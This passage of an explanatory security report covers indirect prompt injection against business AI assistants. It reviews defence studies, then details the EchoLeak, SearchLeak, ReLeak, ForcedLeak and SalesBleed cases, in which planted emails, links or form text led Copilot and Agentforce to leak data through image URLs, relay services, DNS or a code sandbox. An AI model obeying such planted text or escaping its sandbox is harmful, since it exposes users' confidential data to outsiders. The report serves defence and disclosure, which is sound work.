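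These attacks were openly labelled as important instructions. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested injections that resemble the document's own content, such as a fake analyst's comment that a risky fund is low-risk. The 45 tasks were split equally among financial, legal and general documents, all synthetic. The table shows the share of these disguised attacks that succeeded, and includes Llama Guard 4, a classifier that blocks whole documents, for comparison.

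| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | 4.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrasing and spotlighting | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

According to Pai, paraphrasing works because it removes the authoritative phrasing that the disguise relies on but keeps the facts. Paraphrasing also slightly raised the share of tasks that each model completed. Most cells in the table are based on 90 trials, so small differences mean little. Spotlighting reduced successful attacks on Haiku from 13 to 6, which could be due to chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the drop from 19 to 3 with paraphrasing on Gemini.

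Financial documents were the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 26.7% to 33.3% of the time without a defence. Paraphrasing lowered the rate to 6.7% on Haiku, 13.3% on Llama and 3.3% on Gemini. For legal and general documents, the rate after paraphrasing was 6.7% or less, except for general documents on Llama (13.3%). Pai suggests that financial writing is full of authoritative recommendations, so a fake one survives paraphrasing more easily.

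Pai advises deployers to choose paraphrasing if they use only one of these methods, to test it on the model they run, and not to rely on Llama Guard alone. For financial work, Pai also advises adding controls in the system's architecture. Pai recommends combining paraphrasing with spotlighting for the greatest protection, but the results hardly support this. Compared with paraphrasing alone, the combination stopped one more attack on Haiku, made no difference on Llama, and let through two more on Gemini.

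Paraphrasing adds one or two seconds and $0.001 to $0.003 per document. A bigger problem for a business is that it can change words that must stay exact, such as by turning "shall" into "should" in a contract or rounding a payment of £4,183.60 to £4,200. The accounts-payable application could paraphrase the supplier's covering email and take the amounts and account numbers directly from the invoice. Pai warns that real business documents are longer and mix authoritative language with fact, so the methods may rank differently on them.

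### False facts in industrial documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) measured how often prompt injection succeeds when business documents are not cleaned. Five models turned source material such as supplier data sheets, inspection notes and shipping manifests into structured records, and the injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 attacked runs (65.1%). The researchers added no defence against injection, but the models had whatever resistance their developers had trained into them. The required output format also forbade extra fields, which may have stopped some attacks that tried to change the format.

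| Task | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Standardised product records | 70.4% |
| Quality-control reports | 70.4% |
| Chemical hazard summaries | 64.0% |
| Maintenance work orders | 64.0% |
| Supplier quotes | 62.8% |
| Customs classification | 59.0% |

The choice of model affected the success rate of injections far more than the task did. Injections succeeded between 83.8% and 89.7% of the time against three small open models, compared with 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. The paper calls this model Sonnet 4.6 in the set-up and Sonnet 5 in the results. The overall figure combines two routes of attack. Injections in the source document, which a cleaner could reach, succeeded 57.0% of the time. Those at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, but an attacker who can write there has already got past any document cleaning.

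Attacks that replaced a true value with a false one succeeded most often, in every run on GPT-4o and in 45% of runs on Claude, which resisted at least 95% of attacks of every other type. In one procurement run, Claude reported an attempt in the document to change the quoted price to one cent, and used the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number did not belong in the document, but printed the number in the warning. A program identified successful attacks by searching the outputs for telltale text, so it may have counted some warnings as successful attacks.

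Cleaning would help with the falsifications that came as instructions to change a value, but it does little when the document states the false value itself. Geng and colleagues planted false statements in the material a model used to answer questions, and 81% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 78% with DataFilter and 82% with PromptArmor. An invoice that prints a fraudster's account number in the usual place contains no instruction to remove. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important values against more than one source, which for an account number means comparing it with the vendor record.

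### Text that only the parser reads

The software that extracts text from a file (the parser) also picks up text that a clerk cannot see, such as white text on a white background in a PDF or text outside the visible area of a web page.

Removing hidden text from web pages adds little processing time. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested this on systems that retrieve web pages to answer questions. Stripping hidden and off-screen text as pages arrived added 3.1% to the processing time, and converting unusual characters to a standard form added less than 0.5%. With all of the tested defences switched on, attacks hidden in web pages succeeded about 4% of the time, even when the system retrieved ten pages per question instead of three. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more often, but cleaning still gave better results than no cleaning.

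A company can't delete all invisible text, however. Scanners often add an invisible text layer to a PDF so that people can search it, and deleting this layer would leave the model with no text from a scanned invoice. The connector can instead render each page as an image, run text recognition, and compare the result with the extracted text. An invisible layer that matches the page is harmless, but if it contains an extra paragraph, the connector can drop the paragraph or send the invoice to a clerk.

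### Instructions that belong in the document

Contracts and installation manuals consist largely of instructions, and even an invoice may ask the customer to quote an order number or pay by a certain date. A cleaner that removes such sentences leaves a document that looks complete, so the error is harder to notice than a blocked invoice. If the printing firm sends a corrected invoice with a note that it replaces an earlier one, and the cleaner deletes the note, the company may pay both.

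AgentDojo hardly tests for this kind of damage. Li and colleagues point out that the older benchmarks contain few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can score well by ignoring them all. They wrote 60 tasks that each include at least one instruction the agent has to follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Geng and colleagues ran both cleaners on these tasks with GPT-4o as the main model. The agent completed 56% of its tasks with no defence, 25% with DataFilter and 6% with PromptArmor. The attack success rate fell from 40% to 3% with DataFilter and 1% with PromptArmor, but an agent that abandons most of its tasks also gives attackers fewer chances to hijack it.

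The company should therefore keep every original document and record what the cleaner removed. The application can show the deleted passages beside the proposed payment, as plain text that never goes back to the model. A clerk who sees that the cleaner removed a note about a replaced invoice can correct the mistake in seconds. For contracts, it may be safer to leave the text alone and limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

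### Keeping labels until the gateway

Cleaning a retrieved document requires identifying its text, but a gateway usually receives a document such as an invoice already merged with the company's instructions. The gateway that Alam, Islam and colleagues built for *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) receives the parts as separate segments, each labeled with its role, priority and provenance. The priorities follow OpenAI's ranking, with retrieved documents at the bottom.

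The gateway runs three checks before it forwards a request:

1. It searches the user's message and the documents for suspicious phrases and calculates a risk score, which cannot block a request by itself.
2. It looks for text that imitates the markup of a higher-ranking role, and can remove that markup.
3. It blocks the request if a low-ranking segment contains a forbidden kind of instruction, such as one to change the output format.

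The labels let the gateway treat the same sentence differently depending on its source. For example, an instruction to answer in a particular format is normal in the company's own template but suspicious in an invoice. The gateway could also run DataFilter on the invoice alone, with the clerk's request as the task, and log which supplier's document caused a problem.

In a test on 150 requests, the gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests. The median delay was only 0.04 milliseconds because the checks only match patterns. But the researchers wrote the test set themselves, and their example attack contains the kind of phrase the rules match. They acknowledge that paraphrased attacks may get past the patterns, and Pai's fake analyst's comment probably would. With only 50 harmless requests in the test, the actual rate of wrongly blocked requests could be as high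 as about 6%. The labels are more useful than the rules because a company can attach better checks to them.

The accounts-payable application has to change in several places to supply the labels. The connector must record the source of each email and attachment when it collects them. If the application splits a contract into passages for searching, it must store the label with every passage. It must also send the gateway a list of labelled segments instead of a single string. If suppliers can edit their own addresses in the vendor record, those fields need their own labels. The company's software must assign all the labels, because a supplier could write a false one into a document.

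The assistant calls the model several times per invoice. If the model summarises an invoice and the application puts the summary into the next prompt, the summary should keep the invoice's low priority. But Alam and colleagues' gateway examines each request separately and does not track text between calls. Its protection also ends once it forwards the request, because nothing forces the closed model to follow the ranking. A program can enforce the labels on tool calls, as the research system CaMeL does, but this requires redesigning the agent.

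### Cleaning at intake or at each query

The accounts department can clean a document once, when it arrives, or each time the assistant reads it. Cleaning at intake happens before anyone is waiting, so the company can use slow methods such as text recognition. It also avoids repeated work. For example, the assistant might consult the same 13,000-token supplier contract for 300 invoices a year. A filter that writes 150 tokens a second takes almost a minute and a half to copy the contract. Repeating this at every query would take more than seven hours of computing over the year, and a clerk would have to wait each time.

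A document can change after the scan. A supplier may replace a file in a shared folder, or an email may link to a web page that changes the next day. For shared files, the company can let the assistant read only the stored, cleaned copy. If the assistant has to read the live file, the connector can store a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) during the scan and clean the file again whenever the fingerprint changes. A linked page needs cleaning each time the assistant fetches it.

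Intake cleaning also happens before anyone knows what the assistant will be asked to do. Wang and colleagues found that a filter deletes harmless instructions when it isn't given the task. This is manageable for invoices, because nearly all of them serve the same purpose and the company can give the filter a fixed task, such as recording the payment details and terms. It is harder for manuals and contracts. If a clerk asks what the contract requires before a machine can be returned, a filter given the payment task may already have deleted the answer.

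This department can sensibly split the work between intake and query time. At intake, the connector handles invisible text, labels each source and cleans the invoice with the fixed task. At query time, the application checks the fingerprint and cleans only what intake could not cover: linked pages, vendor-record fields that have changed since the last scan, and originals needed to answer an unusual question. The vendor record needs a separate pass because the assistant requests it only after reading the invoice.

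Stored clean copies also go out of date when the company updates its filter. The new version may remove injections that the old one missed, or keep sentences that the old one deleted by mistake. The company should record which version cleaned each document and run the new one on the originals, starting with the contracts and supplier files the assistant reads most often.

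## Data leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce

A company can clean documents or label their sources only if it controls the software that assembles the prompt. When it buys a finished assistant, the vendor controls that software. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files, and Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. Both products use the company's confidential data, but the vendor runs most of the defences and the company can change only the settings the vendor offers.

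Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed three sets of flaws in Copilot (EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak) and two in Agentforce (ForcedLeak and SalesBleed). All five let a prompt injection send a customer's data to an outsider. The researchers work for Aim Security, Varonis, Cato Networks, Noma Security and Zenity, which sell security products and benefit when such flaws cause alarm. Microsoft and Salesforce repaired the flaws, so there is little doubt that they were real, but claims about which product would have prevented them deserve more suspicion.

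### Microsoft's published layers

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches material the employee has permission to open, including email, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. An outsider without access to the company's Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email alongside confidential files.

Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

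The probabilistic defences deal with incoming text. One is spotlighting, which Microsoft developed. It can put markers around outside text, insert a special character between all the words, or encode the whole text in a form the model can decode. Microsoft says it uses spotlighting internally, but doesn't specify which form Copilot uses. Another defence is an injection classifier, which Microsoft trains on known attacks in several languages. Microsoft sells one to developers as Prompt Shields, and Copilot has its own, the XPIA classifier (for "cross-prompt injection attack").

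The deterministic defences limit the damage. Customers can restrict which files Copilot uses, and an employee has to approve and send any email that Copilot drafts. Microsoft also restricts links and images in Copilot's answers, because their web addresses can contain confidential text, and whoever runs the server at such an address can read it. A link leaks data only if the employee clicks it, but a browser fetches an image automatically. Zenity traces the image technique back to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against a Bing agent. Microsoft blocked image leaks after a report from Rehberger, and then blocked some kinds of untrusted links.

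Microsoft doesn't expect to stop every injection, and tries to design its products so that a successful one does no harm. Its guidance likewise advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to plan to contain it. By this standard, an injection that gets past the classifier is foreseeable, and Copilot fails only if the data gets out.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The attack began with an email from outside the company, which the employee did not need to open. If the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and leak confidential data. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click", although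 the employee still has to use Copilot.

Four layers failed, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*:

1. The injection classifier passed the email as ordinary business correspondence.
2. The filter that removes outside links and images from answers did not recognise every valid way of writing them.
3. The browser could load images only from domains on an approved list, a mechanism called a Content Security Policy. The list excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft Teams, and a Teams service would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf.
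4. Copilot normally cites the material it uses, but the injection could stop it from citing the malicious email.

The approval step for outgoing email did not stop the leak because the data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer, not through an email.

EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's prompt: the chat history, the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever mail or files Copilot had retrieved. That is less than the user's whole mailbox, but it probably includes the confidential document the user was asking about.

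TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. Ravia, who led the research, believes no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

Ravia calls the underlying fault a "scope violation" because an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to internal data. This gives defences a more precise target than injection in general. They could look for outside text that asks for information beyond its own contents, even if it reads like a normal message to an employee. Ravia says Aim has built a product that does this, but his report includes no test of it.

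### SearchLeak, June 2026

SearchLeak started with a link instead of an email. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that judge links by their domain were unlikely to block it. The address included a query for Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out as soon as the employee clicked. Marking retrieved documents as untrusted would probably not have helped, because the malicious text arrived as the employee's own request.

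Two further controls failed. Microsoft cleaned each answer so that the browser would display any code in it as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it streamed, so it requested the image before the cleaning began. The approved list should then have stopped the data from leaving, but it included Bing. One of Bing's features fetches an image from any address it receives, and its request to the attacker's server carried the data. The browser's rules did not apply to that second request because it came from Bing's computers.

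Taler demonstrated the attack by leaking the subject line of an email. Subject lines can contain one-time login codes, some valid for several minutes, so even a small leak could let an attacker into another account. The attack could also access calendar entries, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws, on 4 June 2026. It rated the flaw critical, though it scored only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, partly because the attack needed a click. EchoLeak, which needed none, scored 9.3. Taler's report doesn't give the date Varonis informed Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

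Varonis had already used the same entry point in an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. It reported that attack, called Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the entry point also worked on Enterprise Search, which should have had stronger protection. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every flaw reported to it, but its fix for Copilot Personal evidently did not cover Enterprise Search.

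Businesses already advertise through links that carry instructions to an assistant. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, typically behind buttons that offer to summarise a page. The prompts tried to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This shows that people outside security research know the technique and find it easy to use, although none of these prompts stole data.

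### ReLeak, December 2026

The team that found EchoLeak also found ReLeak. Cato Networks bought their company, Aim Security, in September 2025, and the researchers published their new findings on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they used AI agents to write and test malicious emails, which Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop. As with EchoLeak, the employee did not have to open the email, click anything or approve an action.

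This time the researchers found three ways to get data out:

- Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server when it fetched the image.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software visited the address while processing the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server from its sandbox, which was supposed to have no outside connection.

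Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the second route could leak data after the chat had ended. An employee who closed Copilot because its answer looked odd might not have prevented the leak. The third route sent data out of the sandbox, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Rubrik, another security company, had reported an earlier escape from the same sandbox in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April, according to a Japanese report on HeadTopics.

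Any of the three routes could expose email, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to open. Each worked on its own, but the researchers did not demonstrate all three in a single attack. They reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Cato was not aware of any affected customers.

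When Cato published its findings, only the sandbox flaw had a full public CVE record, with a severity score of 8.6. The records for the other two flaws did not yet contain details, so outsiders had to rely mostly on Cato's account.

### Trusted services as exits

The Copilot disclosures describe five routes out, four of which passed through some other Microsoft service.

| Disclosure | What Copilot produced | What carried the data out | Main outbound control that failed |
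|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image in its answer | Microsoft Teams | Link filter and approved domains |
| SearchLeak | An image in an unfinished answer | Bing | Late cleaning and approved domains |
| ReLeak | An image in its answer | Bing | Restrictions on images |
| ReLeak | A file containing an address | Background file processing | Restrictions on Copilot's answers, which did not cover this route |
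| ReLeak | Running code | The code sandbox | Network isolation |

A list of approved domains protects data only if none of the approved services will pass it on. Teams and Bing could both relay data to a stranger's server, even though Microsoft runs them and had good reason to trust them. The list in Ravia's report had nearly 30 entries, many of which covered every service under a domain. Bing was already on it in June 2025, a year before Varonis disclosed how to send data out through it. Blocking the Teams route could not stop a leak through Bing, and even a perfect list of domains for the browser would not have affected the file-processing software or the sandbox, since neither used the employee's browser.

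It is unclear whether ReLeak used the same Bing feature as SearchLeak. If it did, Microsoft's first fix was incomplete. If not, Microsoft had fixed one feature and left a similar weakness in another. Either way, Cato reported a leak through Bing within about three months of Microsoft assigning SearchLeak its CVE number.

Taler recommends reviewing every approved domain for services that fetch addresses supplied by users, and cleaning answers before the browser displays any part of them. A company that builds its own assistant can also display only plain text, which closes the image and link routes completely but also removes charts and clickable sources. The company still has to check what happens to files the assistant creates, since mail scanners and preview tools may open addresses inside them.

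Cato's researchers think Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak, and that each new Copilot feature creates another way for data to leak. The repeated use of Bing supports their view. Microsoft's layers of defence still make attacks harder. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each needed several flaws, and Taler acknowledges that SearchLeak would have failed if Microsoft had fixed any one of its three. But Microsoft has no permanent fix for the injection itself, so when it closes one route for leaking data, an attacker can reuse much of the earlier attack while looking for another.

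### A public form that fills the customer database

Companies that use Salesforce can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites, where anyone interested in a product can leave contact details and a message. Salesforce turns each submission into a lead, a record of a possible sale, in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. The free-text field holds about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), so a stranger can write far more than a product enquiry needs.

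When an employee later asks an Agentforce agent to handle the lead, the agent reads the stranger's text from the company's own database. The record has the same format as one typed by a salesperson, and the agent may open it alongside genuine customer accounts. Storing the message makes it no more reliable, but can hide that it came from outside. The accounts-payable assistant has the same problem with vendor records that suppliers can edit. A provenance label on the message field would record where the text came from, but in Agentforce only Salesforce can make the agent take the label into account.

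Noma Security used such a form for ForcedLeak, which it disclosed in September 2025. Instructions in a lead could make the agent collect CRM data and put it in an image URL. The flaw scored 9.4 for severity and affected companies that had turned on Web-to-Lead. In The Hacker News (2025), Ravia described it as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. The comparison is fair, though it helps Aim sell its product, because in both cases the assistant followed instructions in an outsider's text and the browser sent the data out.

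OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Capsule Security found this weakness after Noma did. Attackers could extract data through public forms in both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and both vendors patched the flaws. The summary lists the flaws as exploited in practice, but this may refer to Capsule's own demonstrations.

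### The expired domain

Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a list of domains from which an agent's page could load images. Salesforce had let the registration of one of these domains expire. Willison explains that Noma's researchers registered it themselves, and the lead data then appeared in their server's logs. The browser allowed the image request because the domain was still on the list.

Domain registrations expire, so a domain that was safe when it was added to the allowlist can later pass to an attacker. In SearchLeak, Microsoft still owned the allowed domain, Bing, but one of Bing's features could relay data. Maintaining the list therefore means checking both who owns each domain and what its services can do. A company could record a responsible person, a reason and a renewal date for each entry. When a project ends, it should remove the domain from the list before letting the registration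 lapse. A monthly script can check that each domain still belongs to the expected owner, but a person has to judge whether a new feature could relay data.

Noma informed Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. The company regained control of the expired domain, corrected the list and introduced Trusted URLs, which prevents agents from sending output to unapproved addresses. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that the patches were in place by 8 September.

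Trusted URLs is a more general fix than buying back the domain, because it restricts the agent's output before the browser handles it. However, the list of approved URLs must be kept up to date, and the mechanism must recognise an address to block it.

### SalesBleed and the second repair

In 2026, Zenity got around the Trusted URLs filter with an attack that again began with a Web-to-Lead form and needed no click from the victim (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Text planted in the form made the agent look up other records and leak them.

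The data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a site's address before connecting to it. The lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner, so the requested name can carry information to that owner. A control that only inspects connections to websites may therefore act after the data has left.

Zenity's demonstration leaked company names and deal sizes. The researchers point out that the attack could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. They reported the flaw in June, Salesforce finished fixing the filter on 18 August, and Zenity published its report on 24 September.

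The fixes for both Agentforce flaws addressed how data got out. Text from the form still becomes a customer record, as it must for the form to be useful. The fixes also don't remove malicious leads that outsiders have already submitted. A lead from the summer of 2025 could still be in the database a year later, and an agent that reads it might leak data if someone has since found another way to get data out. This is a good reason to search old leads as well as new ones.

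### What the customer can change

The customer and the vendor each control part of every defence.

| Area | What the customer can do | What only the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | Set permissions and sensitivity labels; limit connected sources | Make the assistant respect them |
| Outside text | Restrict form fields; choose which agents read leads | Repair the classifier and mark untrusted text |
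| Outbound routes | Enforce Trusted URLs in Salesforce; remove old entries | Repair link filters, page rules, relay services and sandboxes |
| Logs | Watch for strange searches and outgoing requests | Search the logs of its own servers |

Restricting permissions usually offers the most protection. Copilot can open whatever the employee can, so if a clerk still has access to an old payroll folder, an injection in a supplier's email could expose payroll data. Removing unneeded access would not have stopped EchoLeak, but it would have reduced the data it could leak. Ravia's claim that no setting could have prevented the attack is therefore compatible with Microsoft's advice to restrict access.

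Microsoft's customers can also attach sensitivity labels to files and use its Purview software to stop Copilot from summarising them, but this works only if Copilot obeys the labels. Cyberoo, a security company, describes a bug that let Copilot summarise emails even though customers had correctly labelled them as confidential and protected them with data-loss rules. Microsoft confirmed the bug, which customers could not have fixed themselves. A company may prefer to keep its most sensitive files in a location that Copilot does not index.

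Agentforce customers can separate the three conditions that Zenity says made SalesBleed possible: the agent reads records submitted by outsiders, it can display links or images, and its tools have access to sensitive data. An agent that sorts new leads may need only the lead itself and a list of sales regions. If it can't query customer accounts, instructions in a lead can't make it leak them. A company that needs one agent to both sort leads and query accounts could have an employee read each new lead first, though this would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

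According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma advised customers after ForcedLeak to enforce Trusted URLs, search existing leads for unusual instructions, and check all text that outsiders can submit. Enforcing Trusted URLs is the easiest of these. Searching leads has the same weaknesses as any injection filter.

Logs can help, but they record only part of an attack. Taler suggests watching for Copilot search links that contain page code and for unusual requests to Bing's image service. In SearchLeak, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft and Bing, so the company's network logs would not have included the attacker's address. The document route in ReLeak leaves even less evidence, because Microsoft's computers send the request and it never crosses the customer's network. A customer that suspects such a leak has to ask Microsoft to investigate.

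### Patches, delays and known victims

Central control also helps customers. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak on its servers, every customer received the fix without installing anything. If companies ran the software themselves, some would have taken months to apply the patch, and attackers could have studied the published reports in the meantime. In all five cases, the vendor had fixed the flaw before the researchers published.

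| Flaw | Reported to the vendor | Repaired | Made public | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | No customers affected, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | By 8 September 2025 | September 2025 | Demonstration by Noma |
| SearchLeak | Date not given by Varonis | By June 2026 | June 2026 | No malicious use found, according to Microsoft |
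| SalesBleed | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | Demonstration by Zenity |
| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | No affected customers known to Cato |

Microsoft's statements about whether EchoLeak and SearchLeak were exploited are stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak, because Microsoft can search its own server records, while Cato reported only what it had heard. Victims would have had trouble noticing a leak, since EchoLeak could hide the source of its instructions and SearchLeak took only a moment. The lack of known victims makes widespread theft unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few careful attacks on particular companies.

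Customers were exposed from the time each flaw was reported until it was fixed, and earlier if someone else had already found it. Microsoft took up to five months to fix EchoLeak. It closed ReLeak's sandbox route 28 to 50 days after Cato's report, and the image route after 87 to 109 days. Keeping the flaws secret until then made sense, because publication would have helped attackers more than customers, who could not fix the software themselves. But customers could not respond to flaws they didn't know about, and had to rely on limits they had already set.

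An accounts department that uses Copilot to summarise supplier emails could run it from an account that can open the invoice folder and little else. If a supplier's email contained an attack unknown to Microsoft and the department, the attacker might still obtain invoices, but not payroll data, contracts or the finance director's mail.

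## Access rules outside the model

An accounts department that builds its own assistant can control which folders the assistant opens. It can also use ordinary software to decide which tools the assistant may call and with what values. *Agentic security*, published in September 2026, gives guidance on doing this for agents that companies already run. It is a chapter of the 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson, a SANS fellow, wrote it with three AWS security specialists.

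Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports the argument that "the model is never the control". A system prompt may tell an agent to show users only what they are cleared to see, but someone can talk the agent into revealing more. The limit therefore has to be in software that no text in the prompt can change.

The chapter offers a framework rather than an experiment, and AWS sells services that implement much of it. AWS also sponsored the corresponding session at the event, according to the SANS Institute. But Microsoft also tells developers to start an agent's permissions at zero, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing agentic AI systems with the ORCHIDEAS framework* derives the same practice from long-established security principles.

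### Limiting what the agent can fetch

When an agent looks something up for a user, the software should run the query with that user's permissions, so that the agent can't open records the user couldn't open. Before the results reach the model, the software should also remove anything the user isn't allowed to see. Most companies already have a system that grants access by job role or by attributes such as department, and the agent can use it.

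If the clerk can access only British suppliers' records, an injected instruction to fetch payroll files or German vendor records returns nothing, whatever the model requests. But the instruction can still expose anything the clerk can access, which is why similar limits in Copilot did not prevent EchoLeak or ReLeak.

### Refusing every call that no rule permits

The guidance describes default-deny for tool calls as the most critical pattern in agent security. A policy engine refuses any call that no rule allows, so the agent cannot use a newly installed tool until someone writes a rule for it. This protection works from the first day, whereas monitoring for unusual behaviour needs at least 30 days of data before the company can tune its alerts.

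Permission to use a tool is often too broad by itself. WorkOS, a software vendor, gives the example of an agent that needs one customer's record but can request all of them because it has permission to read the customer database. The engine therefore has to check the call's arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as a customer number or an amount.

Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest two tools for this: Cedar, a policy language that AWS created, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a request. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a single forbid rule overrides every permit. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, gives an insurance example in which one rule lets all authenticated users call every tool and another forbids policyholders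 to call the tool that summarises everyone's claims. The broad permit largely undoes Cedar's default refusal. Any tool the company adds later is open to all authenticated users until someone forbids it, so a payment system should have a separate permit for each tool.

The engine also needs trustworthy facts to compare. If a rule requires the account number in a payment to match the vendor record, the application itself must fetch the recorded number from the database. If the model supplied both numbers, an injection could make them match.

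High-impact actions go to a person, even when the system has high confidence that they are safe. This makes sense because an injection that misleads the model may also raise its confidence score. Low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended.

### Rules for the accounts-payable assistant

A plain-language rule set for the assistant could look like this:

1. The assistant may read the invoice mailbox, and the vendor records and purchase orders of suppliers assigned to the clerk who is using it.
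2. It may propose a payment to an approved supplier for an invoice the company has not already paid.
3. The account number must match the vendor record.
4. The amount, added to earlier payments on the same purchase order, must not exceed the order's total.
5. The clerk approves every payment. If it is above £10,000, or the supplier's account number changed in the past 30 days, a second person must phone the supplier on a number already on file and approve it too.
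6. The assistant may reply only to the supplier's address on file, using a fixed message that gives the invoice number, its status and the payment date.
7. The engine refuses everything else, including any change to a vendor record.

The printing firm sends its invoice for £4,200 against a purchase order for £5,000. The assistant reads the invoice, fetches the vendor record and proposes the payment. The application looks up the recorded account number, the order total and the payment history, and the engine compares them with the proposal. Everything agrees, so the payment goes to the clerk.

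The table compares this payment with two that result from injections. In one, an attacker's hidden text replaces the account number. In the other, the printing firm itself is dishonest, and its hidden text makes the assistant propose paying the full value of the order.

| Check | Genuine invoice | Attacker's account | Inflated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier, unpaid invoice | Passes | Passes | Passes |
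| Account matches vendor record | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Amount within the £5,000 order | £4,200, passes | £4,200, passes | £5,000, passes |
| Result | Goes to the clerk | Refused | Goes to the clerk |

The engine stops the payment to the attacker without having to recognise an injection. If the model then tries to change the vendor record or email it to a stranger, the engine refuses those calls too. The log would then contain three refused calls from one invoice, the kind of early warning David C recommends watching for. The guidance also calls for circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold. The company could set that threshold at three refusals.

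The inflated payment satisfies every rule because the rules check who receives the money, where it goes and how much the order allows, but not whether the company owes it. The clerk may notice the extra £800 if the screen displays the original invoice beside the proposal. The company could also compare the amount with a delivery record that the supplier can't edit, if warehouse staff keep one.

These rules also depend on the vendor record being correct. If a fraudster persuades someone to change the account number in that record, rule 3 will permit payments to the fraudster. For 30 days after the change, the phone call in rule 5 should expose the fraud. After that, payments of up to £10,000 need only the clerk's ordinary approval, so the company should also make the call before it changes the record.

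A stricter design leaves the account number out of the tool call. The model names the supplier and invoice, and the payment software looks up the account, so an injection has no account number to change. But the company loses the warning that a mismatch provides, unless other software compares the number printed on the invoice with the record. A sponsored article by the security company Sophos in SC Media recommends a similar design for passwords, in which a separate process holds the credential and the agent can choose only the tool and its parameters.

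### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

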